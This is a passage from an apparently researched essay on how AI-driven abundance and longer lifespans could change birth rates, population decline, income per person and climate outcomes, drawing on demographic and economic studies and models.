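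Housing wealth has a similar effect. According to studies that Tsai and colleagues cite, birth rates rose by 2.1 per cent in the United States and 2.4 per cent in Denmark for every $12,000 that homes gained in value. That is roughly 18 to 20 per cent per $100,000, somewhat more than the 12 per cent implied by the Taiwanese lottery. But higher prices also make space for another child more expensive, and a study of China found that this outweighed the wealth effect there.

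Research on job loss is the most relevant to a world in which AI replaces workers before other income replaces their wages. Families have fewer children after the husband loses his job. In Finland, births fell more when a woman lost her job than when a man did, although households lost more income when the man lost his. Opportunity cost does not easily explain this, since a woman without a job gives up less pay to have a baby. Uncertainty about the future, or the wish to re-establish a career first, may have outweighed the extra free time.

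Industrial robots are the nearest precedent for AI taking over jobs. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella compared American regions with more and less exposure to robots. In the more exposed regions, fewer people married, and more couples divorced or lived together unmarried. The total number of births stayed about the same because births outside marriage rose as births within marriage fell. Workers in these regions lost jobs or pay without receiving a share of what the robots produced, so the result is better evidence about an insecure transition than about abundance.

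### Working from home

Remote work frees time for raising children without lowering pay. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a survey covering 38 countries, couples in which both partners worked from home at least one day a week had 0.32 more children over their lives than couples in which neither did. In the American sample, the gap was 0.47 children.

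These gaps may arise partly because people with children look for remote jobs. In the second approach, the researchers therefore asked American workers how a lasting change would affect their plans. Women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan, on average, 0.15 more children if they gained the option to work from home, and 0.10 fewer if they lost it.

The third approach used the spread of remote work after the pandemic. Among women aged 25 to 40 in 2019, the yearly birth rate rose by 4.5 per cent where the share of remote job postings in their occupation and state rose by 10 percentage points. If remote work caused this, it added 68,000 American births in 2024, just under 2 per cent of the total.

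In another version of the paper, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the gap between couples at only 0.2 children worldwide and 0.18 in the United States, and some results for Asian women were not statistically significant. The American gap is less than half that in the other version, so the survey estimates are not very stable. The 2024 births could also include many that women would otherwise have had later.

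Even so, working from home a few days a week seems to raise births about as much as winning a large lottery prize. If that is right, people may be short of time more than money, and abundance would give them far more time than remote work does. But people whose jobs had disappeared would lose the salary and career that remote workers keep.

### The Gulf states and Singapore

Citizens of the Gulf states have lived closer to abundance than almost anyone else. Since the oil boom of the 1970s, their governments have provided free schooling and healthcare, secure public jobs and help with housing. Many families employ live-in migrant workers, who do much of the housework and childcare.

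Birth rates there still fell by more than half. In Saudi Arabia, where citizens are a majority, the UN's estimates put the TFR at about seven in 1980 and 2.3 in 2023. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants far outnumber citizens and have few children there, so national rates understate citizens' fertility. Citizens of these three countries had about six children or more around 1980 and have roughly three or slightly fewer now.

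Births in the Gulf fell despite wealth and household help. Rising incomes cannot explain the fall, because income per person stagnated or dropped for years after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s. Girls' schooling spread quickly and women married later, as in other countries where births fell.

Oil money may have limited the fall in birth rates among Gulf citizens, who have larger families than people in Iran, Turkey and Tunisia. Those three countries are much poorer, and all have total fertility rates below 2. But conservative family norms and the small share of Gulf women who have jobs could also be part of the reason, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

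Singapore became rich through highly paid work, so parents give up a lot of income when they take time to raise children. Its TFR was 0.97 in 2024 and a record low of 0.87 in 2025, down from 1.24 a decade earlier. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told parliament that if this rate lasted, every 100 residents would have 44 children and 19 grandchildren, according to Bernama's *Singapore Fertility Rate Drops To New Low In 2025* (2026).

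IntelliNews calls Singapore the control group for theories that people would have more children if they could afford them. The government has paid a baby bonus since 2001 and committed nearly S$7 billion ($5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. That is about S$250,000 for each of the 27,500 babies born to residents in 2025, although much of the money goes to families with older children.

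The sum is a little under 1 per cent of Singapore's GDP, while rich countries spend 1.1 per cent on average, according to figures that Tsai and colleagues cite. It also does little to reduce the hours that parents spend working and preparing their children for exams. Singapore is good evidence that ordinary incentives fail where time is scarce, but it does not show what would happen if nobody needed to work.

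Singapore's government no longer seems to think that money is the main problem. A new workgroup on marriage and parenthood will look at social attitudes and workplaces as well as government policy, according to Strategy Group's *New Workgroup to Review Policies and Galvanise Societal Support*. The workgroup's full report is due in early 2027.

### Two AI scenarios

Sumner imagines two extremes, one in which amusements crowd out children and one in which large families become the centre of life. Neither requires superintelligence, since he thinks robots with human-level ability could let everyone live like a billionaire. Other writers have argued for one or the other.

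*Reversing the global fertility collapse*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, makes the optimistic case that AI-driven growth could make people rich enough to work far less and spend some of their extra time and money on having more children. It cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would be working about 15 hours a week by 2030. Keynes was roughly right about how much richer people would become, but they used most of the gain to buy more things rather than work less.

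People did gain free time in other ways. The essay cites an estimate that the hours a person in Britain could expect to spend outside paid work over a lifetime rose by 60 per cent between 1931 and 2011. The British TFR was about 1.9 in both years. Many of those extra hours probably came in retirement, too late to have children, so the comparison does not show what young adults would do with more free time.

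Robots that looked after children would make raising a child cheaper more directly. There are no data on them yet, so the closest evidence comes from families with cheap human help. Gulf families have that help and still have about three children, but about one in five Singaporean households employs a live-in domestic worker, and births there are among the lowest in the world, so childcare alone is not enough to keep births high. Many parents also seem to want more time with their children, judging by the American lottery winners who stopped working to be with their babies. A robot nanny would not give parents that time unless it also did the cooking and cleaning.

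The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* makes the pessimistic case. Its author, Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, expects AI companions and better entertainment to draw young people away from dating. He also expects AI to take jobs from young men, which would make them less likely to marry. He thinks robot childcare is a long way off, because ordinary physical tasks are still harder for machines than advanced mathematics.

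The part about jobs has the most evidence, from the studies of job loss and men's earnings. On entertainment, Hess cites Brazil, where births fell as soap operas about small families reached more of the country. But viewers may have been copying those families, and AI entertainment might not show small ones. Hess also notes that births have fallen a lot since the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, but much else happened in those years, including a recession.

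He offers no data on AI companions and admits that nobody knows how many people will prefer them to a partner. Even people who treat a companion only as entertainment might go on fewer dates, but they might not have been dating much anyway. Surveys that followed the same young adults for several years could begin to distinguish these possibilities well before any effect appeared in the number of children people end up having.

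Both scenarios could happen, one after the other. If AI removed jobs years before governments replaced the lost income, births would probably fall first, as they do when people lose work. Some people would only be delaying having children, but women in their late thirties would have little time left to catch up unless medicine had extended their fertile years by then.

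## What longer, healthier lives do to the number and timing of births

Women reach menopause at about 50, and that age has barely changed while life expectancy has doubled. A treatment that slowed ageing everywhere except in the ovaries would add decades to women's lives but no childbearing years. Births would probably still change, because people who expected to live to 150 would plan their schooling, careers and savings differently. A treatment that also extended fertility would let women have children much later, and perhaps have more.

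### Postponement without a deadline

Bongaarts and Feeney (1998), in *On the quantum and tempo of fertility*, proposed the standard correction for the tempo effect:

adjusted TFR = TFR / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the number of years by which the average age of mothers rises in one calendar year. If the TFR is 1.5 and mothers' average age rises by 0.1 a year, the adjusted rate is 1.5 / 0.9, or 1.67.

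The correction works because postponement spaces out the births to successive cohorts. If mothers' average age at childbirth rises by 0.1 years each calendar year, women born a year apart have their children 1.11 years apart instead of one. Ten calendar years then contain the births to nine cohorts, so the yearly rate is nine-tenths of completed family size.

Bongaarts and Feeney apply the formula separately to first, second and later births. If they combined them, a fall in third births, which come late, would lower the average age of mothers even if nobody had children any earlier. They also assume that whatever makes women postpone births in a given year affects women of all ages equally, which is only roughly true.

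Corrected for the timing of births, American fertility had stayed very close to two children per woman for 25 years, although the total fertility rate (TFR) had been below replacement. Bongaarts and Feeney also attributed most of Taiwan's low fertility since the mid-1980s to timing. The American result held up, since women born in 1978 went on to have 2.2 children on average. Taiwan's TFR has since fallen below 1, too low for postponement alone to explain.

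If medicine extended women's fertile years, births could continue to be postponed for much longer than is possible now. Suppose the average age at childbearing rose from 30 to 60 over a century, or 0.3 years per calendar year, and every woman still had two children. The TFR would be 1.4 throughout that century. If the same change took only 40 years, the TFR would be 0.5, half the rate in Singapore a few years ago, even though women would still have two children each.

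The TFR would return to two once the average age stopped rising, but yearly births would stay at about half their old number.

### Slower generations

Later births also slow any population decline. The long-run growth rate is ln(*R*) / *T*, so doubling the generation length *T* from 30 to 60 years halves the rate at which a population shrinks. At 1.5 children per woman, the yearly decline falls from 1.1 to 0.56 per cent, and the time the population takes to halve rises from 62 to 124 years.

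The table shows how many of 10 billion people would remain after 300 years. It leaves out the effect of longer lives on population size and the transition between generation lengths.

| Children per woman | Mothers aged 30 on average | Mothers aged 45 | Mothers aged 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 million | 70 million | 250 million |
| 1.5 | 350 million | 1.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1.8 | 2.1 billion | 3.6 billion | 4.6 billion |

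At 1.5 children per woman, later births leave more than five times as many people after three centuries as earlier births do. The population would still be shrinking, but there would be more time for something else to raise fertility.

This benefit depends almost entirely on women staying fertile for longer. With today's biology, the average age at childbirth across a whole population probably could not rise much above 38. At 1.5 children per woman, an average of 38 would slow population decline only from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent a year. The calculation assumes that women who start later have just as many children, but so far they have tended to have fewer.

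### The children people say they want

Women have often left fertile years unused. Vogl shows that in Sweden, birth rates among women in their forties fell by more than 77 per cent between 1900 and 1950, largely because couples stopped having children earlier. Between 1950 and 2000, birth rates fell mainly at younger ages, dropping by more than 65 per cent among women under 23. Extra fertile years would have made little difference to women who had stopped by choice, but they might help women who start late and run out of time.

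In *The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility*, Beaujouan and Berghammer (2019) studied women born in the early 1970s in 19 European countries and the United States. They compared the number of children these cohorts reported at ages 20 to 24 that they intended to have with the number they had by about 40. On average, women had fewer children than they had intended, and more of them were childless than had intended to be. In most countries, the gap was largest among highly educated women.

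Young European women usually say they want about two children. In Italy and Spain, women born in the mid-1970s had about 1.4, a shortfall of roughly 0.6. The shortfall was often much smaller elsewhere. If longer fertile lives closed it completely, these countries would reach about two children per woman, still slightly below replacement.

Even that is probably too hopeful. A woman may want fewer children at 35 than she intended at 22, because she has found a career she likes or hasn't found a partner she likes. Fernández and colleagues also found that the number of children young people intend to have has fallen in some countries, so there is a smaller gap between intended and actual births for medicine to close.

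Much of the gap has causes other than age. Spéder and Bálint (2025), in *Heterogeneity in realization of short-term fertility intentions across Europe*, found that people were more likely to have the children they planned to have soon where jobs were stable, inflation was low and the welfare state was strong. More fertile years would give couples longer to wait for a secure job but would not make jobs more secure.

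The French demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that, considering age alone, 91 per cent of women who start trying for a baby at 30 conceive one within four years and carry it to birth. The figure is 84 per cent for those who start at 35 and 64 per cent for those starting at 40.

If every woman delayed her first attempt to conceive from age 30 to 35, about another 7 per cent of women would remain childless. At two children per mother, that would lower completed fertility by roughly 0.14 children per woman. A delay to 40 would lower it by about 0.5. Late starters also have less time for a second or third child, so the full reduction would be somewhat larger.

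Most women start having children well before 40. A 2012 study of six European countries, led by Egbert te Velde, concluded that postponing births had raised involuntary childlessness by only a few percentage points since the 1970s. Running out of time to have children is a serious loss for the people it affects, but it accounts for a small part of low fertility. Geruso and Spears found that most of the recent fall in fertility came from mothers having fewer children, which points the same way.

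### What fertility treatment has added

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, already extends fertility a little. Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries* reports that more than 10 million people have been conceived this way, with about 800,000 born each year. That is 0.6 per cent of the world's births.

The share is much higher in some rich countries. In Spain, assisted reproduction accounts for more than 10 per cent of births (Vazquez 2026, *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*). Spain's TFR is about 1.1, so treatment adds at most about 0.11 children per woman, and less if some of the couples would have conceived without it. Late parenthood explains why Spain has both some of the heaviest use of fertility treatment in the world and some of the lowest fertility.

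The effect on how many children people end up having may be smaller still, because people who count on treatment may wait longer. Some American states require health insurers to cover infertility treatment. In a 2015 study, the economists Matilde Machado and Anna Sanz-de-Galdeano found that these laws led women to delay motherhood but did not increase the number of children they had by the end of their fertile years.

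Israel made IVF almost free in 1994. Naomi Gershoni and Corinne Low found that women there then married later and were more likely to finish university. This is some of the best evidence that people adjust their plans when they expect to stay fertile for longer, and it suggests that extending fertility by a few years would mostly shift births to later ages.

Egg freezing is too recent for anyone to know how it affects the number of children women end up having. Few of the women who froze eggs for non-medical reasons have reached the end of their childbearing years. In most follow-ups published by clinics, fewer than a fifth had returned to use their eggs, some because they had conceived without them and others because they still had no partner.

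IVF is also a limited guide to what better technology would do. It is expensive and unpleasant, and it often fails with the eggs of women over 40. Women in their fifties can already give birth using eggs from younger donors, so the age of the egg seems to matter more than the age of the womb.

### Delaying menopause and making new eggs

No approved treatment slows the ageing of the ovaries, but exercise seemed to do so in mice, according to *One Habit May Delay Ovarian Aging* (Cassella, 2026). A drug may be able to imitate the effect. The tissue that supports the eggs also stiffens with age, and *Blocking One Protein Kept Aging Ovaries 'Soft' in Mice, Extending Fertility* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that mice stayed fertile for longer when researchers blocked one protein involved. No trial has yet shown that a drug delays menopause in women.

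Making new eggs from other cells would avoid the problem of ageing ovaries. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups that lived normal lifespans and had pups of their own.

Doing this with human cells is much harder, but it has come closer. The American company Conception reports in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it has made primary oocytes, the immature cells that grow into eggs, from a blood sample. Its scientists turn blood cells into stem cells, then guide some to become the forerunners of eggs and others to become the helper cells of an ovary. Together these cells form thousands of "mini-ovaries", where the future eggs begin meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes. The future eggs also settle into follicles, the small sacs that each hold an egg in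 a real ovary.

Nobody has yet grown these cells into mature eggs, and the results come from a company that wants to sell the treatment. If the treatment works, a woman could have as many eggs as she needs at almost any age.

A team at Oregon Health & Science University started from skin cells instead, using a version of the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They replaced the nucleus of a donor egg with one from a skin cell, then made the egg discard half of its chromosomes. The team could fertilise these eggs, according to Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*.

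But the chromosomes do not yet divide correctly. In 2025, a member of the team estimated that clinical trials were at least a decade away (Saey, *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*). The method also needs a donor egg for every egg it produces, which would limit how many women could use it.

AI may shorten the laboratory part of that decade, but it can do less to shorten the time needed to check that children conceived in a new way grow up healthy, which is presumably what regulators would most want to know. Eggs made from stem cells could plausibly be in use by the 2040s, long before anyone could confirm a lifespan of 150. Longer fertility might therefore arrive before much longer lives, and help today's girls when they are adults.

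### Second families

If women stayed fertile for an extra 60 years, even one birth a year for every 100 women during that time would raise completed fertility from 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman. American women in their early forties already have children at a slightly higher rate.

If women average 1.5 children, 40 per cent of them would need to have a second family of the same size for the birth rate to reach replacement. They might do so after a divorce, or once their first children had left home, with a century of healthy life ahead of them. Some people say at 50 that they would never want to raise children again, but at that age they are tired and their friends are becoming grandparents.

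Men offer a partial test of how a longer fertile life would affect births. Many can father children into their sixties or later, but few do. Fathers over 50 accounted for only about 0.9 per cent of American births in 2015, which implies roughly three births a year for every 1,000 men in their early fifties, and far fewer after that. Sixty more fertile years at three births a year per 1,000 people would add less than 0.2 children per person.

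That estimate is probably too low, since most men over 50 have partners who can no longer have children, and most expect to be old before a new child grows up. A treatment for ageing would change both. Three births per 1,000 people a year would mean lasting decline, while ten would keep the population stable, and existing data can't show which rate is closer to what people would do. Hughes and colleagues' range of 11.6 to 20 billion people in 2100 reflects the same uncertainty.

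If women did not stay fertile for longer, none of this would happen. They would still have about 30 fertile years in a much longer life, so any change in the number of births would have to come from a change in what they plan.

### How longer lives have changed births so far

Countries where people live longer have fewer births per woman. *A Review of Disease and Development* (2021) finds this correlation in data from 1940 to 2000, but the correlation cannot show that longer lives reduce births. Incomes also rose in those decades, and schooling and contraception spread, all of which affect both lifespans and birth rates.

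To separate cause from correlation, researchers look for changes in death rates that had nothing to do with people's family plans. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose 2007 study the review re-examines, used the spread of penicillin, vaccines and the insecticide DDT after 1940. These saved the most lives in countries where the diseases they targeted had been most common, so each country's earlier disease burden predicted how much its life expectancy would rise.

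They found that longer lives increased the total number of births. But total births also rise when more girls survive to become mothers, so we cannot tell from this whether each woman had more children or fewer. Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde later grouped the same countries by how far their demographic transition had gone. Longer lives mainly increased the population in countries where fertility had not yet begun to fall, but slowed population growth and increased schooling in countries where it had.

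Smallpox vaccination in Sweden provides a cleaner test of how children's deaths affect births. It saved more lives in counties where smallpox had killed more children. Philipp Ager and colleagues, whose study Vogl reviews, found that parents in those counties then had fewer births but just as many surviving children.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 worked in the opposite direction. Jenna Nobles and colleagues found that births later rose among Indonesian parents who had lost children, and in the communities around them. Parents and communities seem to have been replacing the children they had lost. Mothers can conceive again sooner when they stop breastfeeding, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because the deaths of children over two, who had mostly stopped breastfeeding, had the same effect as those of younger ones.

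Slower ageing would not trigger either of these responses, because it would save few children. Sri Lanka is a closer comparison, because deaths in childbirth fell sharply there between 1946 and 1953. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney found that parents responded by keeping their daughters in school about 0.11 years longer for each year added to girls' life expectancy. A longer working life gives women more time to benefit from schooling, and women who stay in school usually have fewer children, and have them later.

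All of these events added years in childhood or early adulthood, so history does not show how young adults would respond to extra healthy years after 75.

### Why longer plans could lower births or raise them

Someone who expects to work for 80 years has good reason to study until 30, and a career that starts at 30 leaves women less time to have children before menopause. People who expect a long old age also need to save more, which leaves less to spend on a family.

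However, a child would take up a smaller part of a longer life. Twenty years of parenting is a quarter of an 80-year life but 13 per cent of a 150-year one. In the earlier example, a child took 10,000 of a parent's 80,000 working hours. If the parent's working life doubled, the child would take a sixteenth of it instead of an eighth, and the parent would have twice the lifetime earnings to pay for raising the child.

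Healthy older relatives could also help with childcare. If people lived to 150 and had children at 30, a newborn could have two parents, four grandparents, eight great-grandparents and 16 great-great-grandparents alive, the oldest about 120. Italian pension reforms that kept grandparents in work for longer seem to have lowered births in close-knit families, which suggests their help matters. If people had children at 60 instead, a newborn would have only six living ancestors, and much of this help would disappear.

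### A model with both AI and longer lives

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) combines AI and longer lives in one economic model. People work and have children in the first part of life and, if they survive, retire in the second. Firms use ordinary capital, labour and AI. Yango simulates a temporary rise in AI's productivity and a temporary rise in people's chance of living into retirement.

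In a model where couples have two children, better AI raises births very slightly because households become richer. Longer life lowers births by about 0.2 per cent, or 0.004 children per couple, because people work more and save more for retirement. The modelled changes in AI and longevity are small, at about 1 per cent each, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

The household's choice in the model works out as

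*n* = (*w* + *d*) / [*κw* (2 + *βγ*)]

where *n* is the number of children, *w* is full-time pay and *d* is income from firms' profits. *κ* is the share of a parent's time that each child takes, which Yango sets at 0.195. *β*, the weight on the future, is 0.96, and *γ*, the chance of surviving into retirement, is 0.93.

If households had no income from profits, wages would cancel out of the equation, and raising them would not change births. AI raises births in this equation only when income from profits, which works much like the transfer in Becker's model, grows faster than wages.

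Longer life enters the model through *γ*, the survival probability, which cannot go above 1. If pay and profits stayed the same, even certain survival would lower births only from 2 to about 1.95. The model doesn't cover an old age three times as long, but putting one into the equation anyway cuts births to about 1.2. That result assumes people spend all the extra years in retirement. If they were healthy enough to keep working, or if abundance made saving unnecessary, most of the effect would disappear.

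Miyake (2022), in *Endogenous childcare costs in R&D based model*, found a similar conflict in an earlier model without separate AI capital. In the model, innovation lowers births by lengthening lives but raises them by reducing the time childcare takes. Births rise only if that time falls fast enough. Neither economist tested these predictions against data on births.

Yango's result for AI reverses if AI replaces workers too easily. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another. Yango sets it at 2 and finds that wages and births would fall if it were above about 3. He considers a value that high implausible because estimates for ordinary machines range from 0.4 to 1.3. But those machines could do only some of the work. Systems that could do almost all of it would be close to perfect substitutes for labour, so abundance would most resemble the high-elasticity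 case he sets aside.

Who receives the profits would then matter a great deal. In Yango's model, they all go to people of working age, who are also the ones having children. If people lived to 150, much of the wealth would probably belong to people over 80 who had spent decades accumulating it, and their children might not inherit it until age 120. Young adults would have neither high wages nor much capital unless governments shared the income from AI or older people gave away some of their wealth.

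## Population size, living standards and planetary limits

A larger population leaves less land, water and metal for each person, but it also produces more ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Whether people would be richer or poorer as the population shrinks depends on which effect is stronger. AI could change the answer, because the rate of new ideas might no longer depend on how many people are looking for them.

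### Ideas and shared resources

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, explains the difference between ideas and physical goods in a 2025 San Francisco Fed talk, *AI and Economic Growth*. Only one person can eat an apple, and giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but a million workers can all use the same new algorithm. Economists call apples and computers rival goods, and ideas non-rival. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas people have ever had, not the number per head.

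Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asked what happens to living standards when the population keeps falling. His model has two equations:

income per person = *A*^*σ*

yearly growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*A* is the stock of ideas and *N* is the population. *σ* measures how strongly ideas raise income, and *α* sets the pace of discovery. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows.

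In a growing population, the extra researchers make up for the rising difficulty, so income can grow at a steady rate. A constant population also keeps getting richer, but more and more slowly. If the population shrinks by a constant share every year, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, and income levels off while the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". The level at which income stops is

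final income / present income = [1 + *g* / (*γη*)]^(*γ*/*λ*)

where *g* is the present growth rate of income, *η* is the yearly rate of population decline, and *γ* is *λσ*/*β*. Jones takes his values from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that ideas are getting harder to find. They make *γ* about one-third. With *g* and *η* both at 1 per cent, income ends up 60 to 90 per cent higher than today.

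The table applies the formula to three fertility rates, with *g* at 1 per cent.

| Lasting TFR | Yearly population decline | Final income compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 90 to 150% higher |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 55 to 85% higher |
| 1.0 | 2.5% | 30 to 45% higher |

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and at that pace a gain of 60 to 90 per cent takes 24 to 32 years. It takes far longer in Jones's model. He reports that the stock of ideas gets halfway to its final level in 85 to 133 years, which corresponds to a population falling by 0.5 per cent a year. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, his formula gives roughly 50 to 75 years.

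In Jones's model, parents have fewer children than would be best for society because they do not take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else. A government could correct this with a subsidy, but not if it acts too late. As the population falls and knowledge accumulates, each additional person adds less to what people already know. In Jones's example, once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1 per cent a year, even the best policy leads to a shrinking population and stagnant income.

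These results are not a forecast, and Jones names several things that could overturn them. If people stopped dying, for example, the population would grow and then level off despite low birth rates, and a constant population would keep finding new ideas.

### Weighing the two effects

Jones's model leaves out natural resources. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put both effects into one model and compared populations that had stopped growing or shrinking at different sizes. The result is short:

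percentage change in income per person for each 1 per cent more people ≈ *λ*/*β* − *φ*

The gain from the extra ideas of a larger population, *λ*/*β*, is about 0.3. The loss from sharing natural resources among more people is *φ*, the share of the world's income that goes to the owners of those resources, about 0.03. The gain is therefore about ten times the loss. A population 10 per cent larger would end up with about 2.7 per cent more income per person, and a population half the size with about 17 per cent less.

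The share of income paid to resource owners is one measure of resource scarcity. *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) illustrates this with a world close to starvation, where people would spend nearly everything they had on food and much of that money would go to the owners of farmland. In the real world, the share paid to landowners and mining companies has stayed small for 50 years while the population doubled, and in the United States it is below 1 per cent.

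The result would reverse if *φ* rose about tenfold, to 30 per cent. Suppose people are using natural resources at twice the sustainable rate and have to halve their use. Eden and Kuruc calculate that *φ* would reach 30 per cent only if labour and machines were very poor substitutes for natural resources, much poorer than evidence from the last half-century suggests.

The argument from prices is weaker because prices only measure things that somebody owns, which leaves out a stable climate and the insects that pollinate crops. Eden and Kuruc consider the benefits of a healthy natural world, but they assume that every society eventually uses nature at a sustainable rate, whatever its size. If larger populations find that harder, the model understates the harm from having more people. Eden and Kuruc also have little confidence in the result for populations much larger than today's.

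It is uncertain how much the extra ideas from a larger population would raise incomes. Kuruc and Manley estimate that a population 25 per cent larger would be about 25 per cent richer per person, which implies an elasticity of income per person with respect to population near 1. An elasticity of 0.27 would give a gain of only 6 per cent. Some studies of places that received many migrants support the higher figure.

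### Countries that had fewer births

The historical record seems to contradict Jones. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, found that output per working-age adult later grew faster in places with lower birth rates. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth* (2026), a country with ten fewer births per 1,000 people in 1950 had about 26 per cent higher GDP per worker in 2020. Total GDP was no lower, so the gain per worker made up for having fewer workers. Wages followed a similar pattern across American local labour markets.

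The researchers propose that firms short of young workers invest in technology to replace them. Countries with fewer births had more patents in automation and computing. Differences in deaths during the Second World War also support this explanation, and suggest that the loss of young people matters more than a smaller population in itself.

Noah Smith doubts on his economics blog, Noahpinion, that this holds in general. People are customers as well as workers, so a smaller population gives firms less reason to buy new machines. He cites an earlier paper, co-written by Acemoglu, that found more innovation in medicines with growing markets.

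Andrew Scott, one of the researchers, is also cautious about the most extreme cases. In Straus's *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, he says that China's births will fall much further than any in the data, and he expects its economy to suffer.

These findings and Jones's model can both be right. A country with few births can still use ideas from other countries, so comparing countries shows how firms respond to scarce workers but not what happens when the whole world has fewer researchers. The world as a whole cannot borrow ideas from elsewhere, though machines might produce them.

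### If AI does the research

In Jones's equation, research counts the same whether people or AI do it. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, AI has to add only about 1 per cent a year to total research effort to cancel the loss, but more to sustain normal productivity growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar equation, with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4. Research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year then raises productivity by 0.75 / 2.4 × 4, or 1.25 per cent a year, close to the historical pace.

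By the same calculation, if AI made research effort grow about fivefold every year for a decade, productivity would end up around 50 times higher, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The effect of the population shrinking by 1 or 2 per cent a year would be too small to notice by comparison.

Other economists expect far less. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only when machines can do the vast majority of these remaining tasks.

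Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to these bottlenecks. He cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another possible limit on growth. In its model, AI speeds up research until firms start combining ideas that are too similar, after which further automation slows the growth of knowledge.

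Population decline is slow enough that even cautious forecasts leave decades for AI to replace the missing researchers. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) likewise finds that productivity can grow faster than the population shrinks if research is productive enough. The Empty Planet is therefore mainly a danger if AI achieves much less than now seems likely.

AI would also change Eden and Kuruc's calculation. If machines found nearly all new ideas, an extra person would add almost none, and their 0.3 figure would fall towards zero. Only the loss from sharing resources would remain, so a larger population would make each person slightly poorer.

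That loss could also grow if cheap AI labour made land or energy the main limit on production, a possibility Alexandrie and Eden allow for, because the owners of those resources would then receive a larger share of income. If that share reached 30 per cent, a population 10 per cent larger would have about 3 per cent less income per person. Abundance would then weaken the economic case for a larger population.

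### Population and the climate

Scientists often divide up the damage that people do to the environment with a formula that Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren developed in the early 1970s:

impact = population × affluence × technology

Affluence is income per person, and technology is damage per dollar of income. In the UN's medium scenario, population grows by about a quarter before it peaks in the 2080s. If income per person rose by 2 per cent a year over the 60 years to that peak, it would more than triple. Total damage would then quadruple if damage per dollar stayed the same, and damage per dollar would have to fall by about three-quarters to keep the total from rising. Affluence would account for most of the increase, and AI-driven abundance would raise its share further.

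Population still multiplies the other two factors. *Is Less Really More* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model of the economy and the climate to test how much fewer births would reduce warming. It compares a future in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and the population shrinks with one in which every low-fertility country immediately rises to replacement level and stays there. Emissions per dollar follow the same path in both and remain above zero for another century.

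| Climate policy | Warming by 2200, shrinking population | Warming by 2200, replacement fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 4.17°C | 4.25°C |
| Very weak policies | 5.89°C | 6.36°C |

Under current policies, the difference in warming is less than a tenth of a degree, although the larger population has over 6 billion more people by 2200. The difference is even smaller by 2100, when the larger population is only 17 per cent bigger. If policy is strict enough to keep warming close to 2°C, population makes no measurable difference.

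The reason is timing, which Budolfson and colleagues show with a simple sum:

total emissions = past emissions + *E* / (*d* − *g*)

If emissions per person fall by 1.8 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year, future emissions will add up to 50 times the present yearly amount, which is about as much as people have emitted so far. If the population stays constant instead, future emissions will add up to about 56 times the present yearly amount. This raises the total of past and future emissions by only 5 or 6 per cent, because by the time the constant population is much larger than the shrinking one, each person emits much less.

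The formula requires *d* to be larger than *g*. If abundance raised energy use faster than clean technology cut emissions, the total would keep growing whatever the birth rate.

Budolfson and colleagues add that a larger population might help. Removing a given amount of carbon dioxide from the air costs the same however many people there are, so with more taxpayers, each would pay less. But this benefit depends on the size of the economy, which AI could enlarge without more people.

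The Musk Foundation helped fund the study, and Elon Musk often warns of population collapse. But the main result follows from how slowly births change the number of adults, so it does not depend on who funded the study.

### Longer lives and the environment

Population growth raises emissions sooner when it comes from longer lives than when it comes from more births. A baby emits little before growing up, but someone who survives at 80 keeps using energy. In the scenario by Hughes and colleagues in which people stop ageing, the world population in 2100 is 47 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, compared with 17 per cent larger if fertility jumps.

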